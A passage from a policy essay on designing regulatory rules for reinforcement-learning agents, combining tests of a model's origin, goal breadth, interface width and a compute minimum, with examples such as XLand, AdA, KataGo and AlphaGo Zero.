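Registration would be cheaper than licensing, but inspectors would still have to find the few runs that matter among an enormous number of entries about robots learning to walk.

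### Combining origin with breadth

No single rule works well for all six systems, but some rules handle cases that others miss. The origin rule handles the test cases well and fails mainly for broad agents trained from scratch. The simplest fix is to exempt training only if it starts from scratch and stays within a small family of tasks. The regime would then cover the XLand agents, which trained on hundreds of thousands of games or more.

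The strongest objection is that nobody has a good way to count tasks. The walking robot practised on five types of terrain, with friction that varied from robot to robot. A CoinRun agent may train on 16,000 levels. If every variation counts as a task, the rule covers ordinary robot training and discourages the variety that makes a controller reliable outside the simulator. If variations don't count, a developer could describe all of XLand as variations on one game.

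A rule that counts goals would work better than one that counts settings. The walking robot's reward always has the same nine terms, and a user can change only the robot's speed and direction. In XLand, each task has a different goal, which the agent receives as an input. An inspector could check both facts in the code, although borderline cases would still need judgment.

A second objection is that even a very broad XLand agent can't read an email or write a program. Covering it would restrict research on an agent that can't yet do much outside its virtual world.

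### Adding the interface and a minimum size

A regulator could answer the second objection by covering from-scratch training only when the tasks are broad and the interface is wide enough for ordinary work. This rule would exempt XLand but cover the same kind of training on a simulated computer with real software, which a simple exemption for training from scratch would miss.

The main argument against this version is that someone can widen an agent's interface after training. They could take an exempt agent that learned to solve new problems quickly in a virtual world, give it new input and output layers, and train it on office software. Half an hour of extra training roughly doubled the first XLand agent's average score on new tasks, although those tasks were in the same world. No experiment has shown that such an agent would adapt quickly to office work. As a precaution, the exemption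 could end whenever someone changes the interface or trains the weights in a new domain, but that would be hard to enforce once the weights were public.

A minimum amount of computation would make either version easier to enforce, because small projects would need no paperwork. MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is probably too high for this purpose. AdA, the later XLand agent that learns new games within minutes, had 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps. By the usual rule of thumb, that is

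6 × 353 million × 100 billion ≈ 2 × 10²⁰

Including image processing and the computation used to choose actions would raise the total, but it could still be well below 10²². A minimum of 10¹⁹ operations would require review for AdA but not for the walking robot or Swift. A single graphics card running at 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach that minimum in about 28 hours. KataGo, at 2.3 × 10¹⁹, would need only a short review because its interface allows only Go moves. The minimum would have to fall as training became more efficient, and it might eventually cover ordinary student projects.

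### Testing the starting model

Training that starts from a general model needs a different combination of rules. The regulator would test the starting model and, if it did well enough, treat game or robot training like any other RL on that model. Gemini would almost certainly pass, so SIMA 2 would be covered. CICERO's language model would probably fail. Qwen3-4B's result would depend on the pass mark. The laundry model would also need a test of physical tasks.

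A weak starting model may improve a great deal during training. One base model became much better at planning after RL on mathematics, probably in part because it learned to give usable answers. The regulator should therefore give a base model some basic instruction training before testing it, and test the finished model again.

The rule would also be hard to enforce. Anyone can download Qwen3-4B and train it cheaply on simple games, as *STRATAGEM* did. A regulator could not find every such run, or every run that trains a simulated robot dog. It could enforce the rule mainly against developers of the strongest models, who are few and easy to identify.

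Together, the combinations would work as follows:

1. If any part of the system started from a general model, or learned to imitate one, the regulator tests that model. If it passes, the rules for general models apply.
2. If the system started from scratch and used less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, including practice games, it is exempt.
3. If it used more, the developer describes the range of goals and the interface. The system is covered only if both are broad.
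4. An exempt system loses its exemption if someone widens its interface or trains it in a new domain.

AlphaGo Zero would need a review at the third step and would then be exempt because its interface allows only Go moves. The plasma controller would be exempt whatever its size because it can only change the voltages of magnetic coils.
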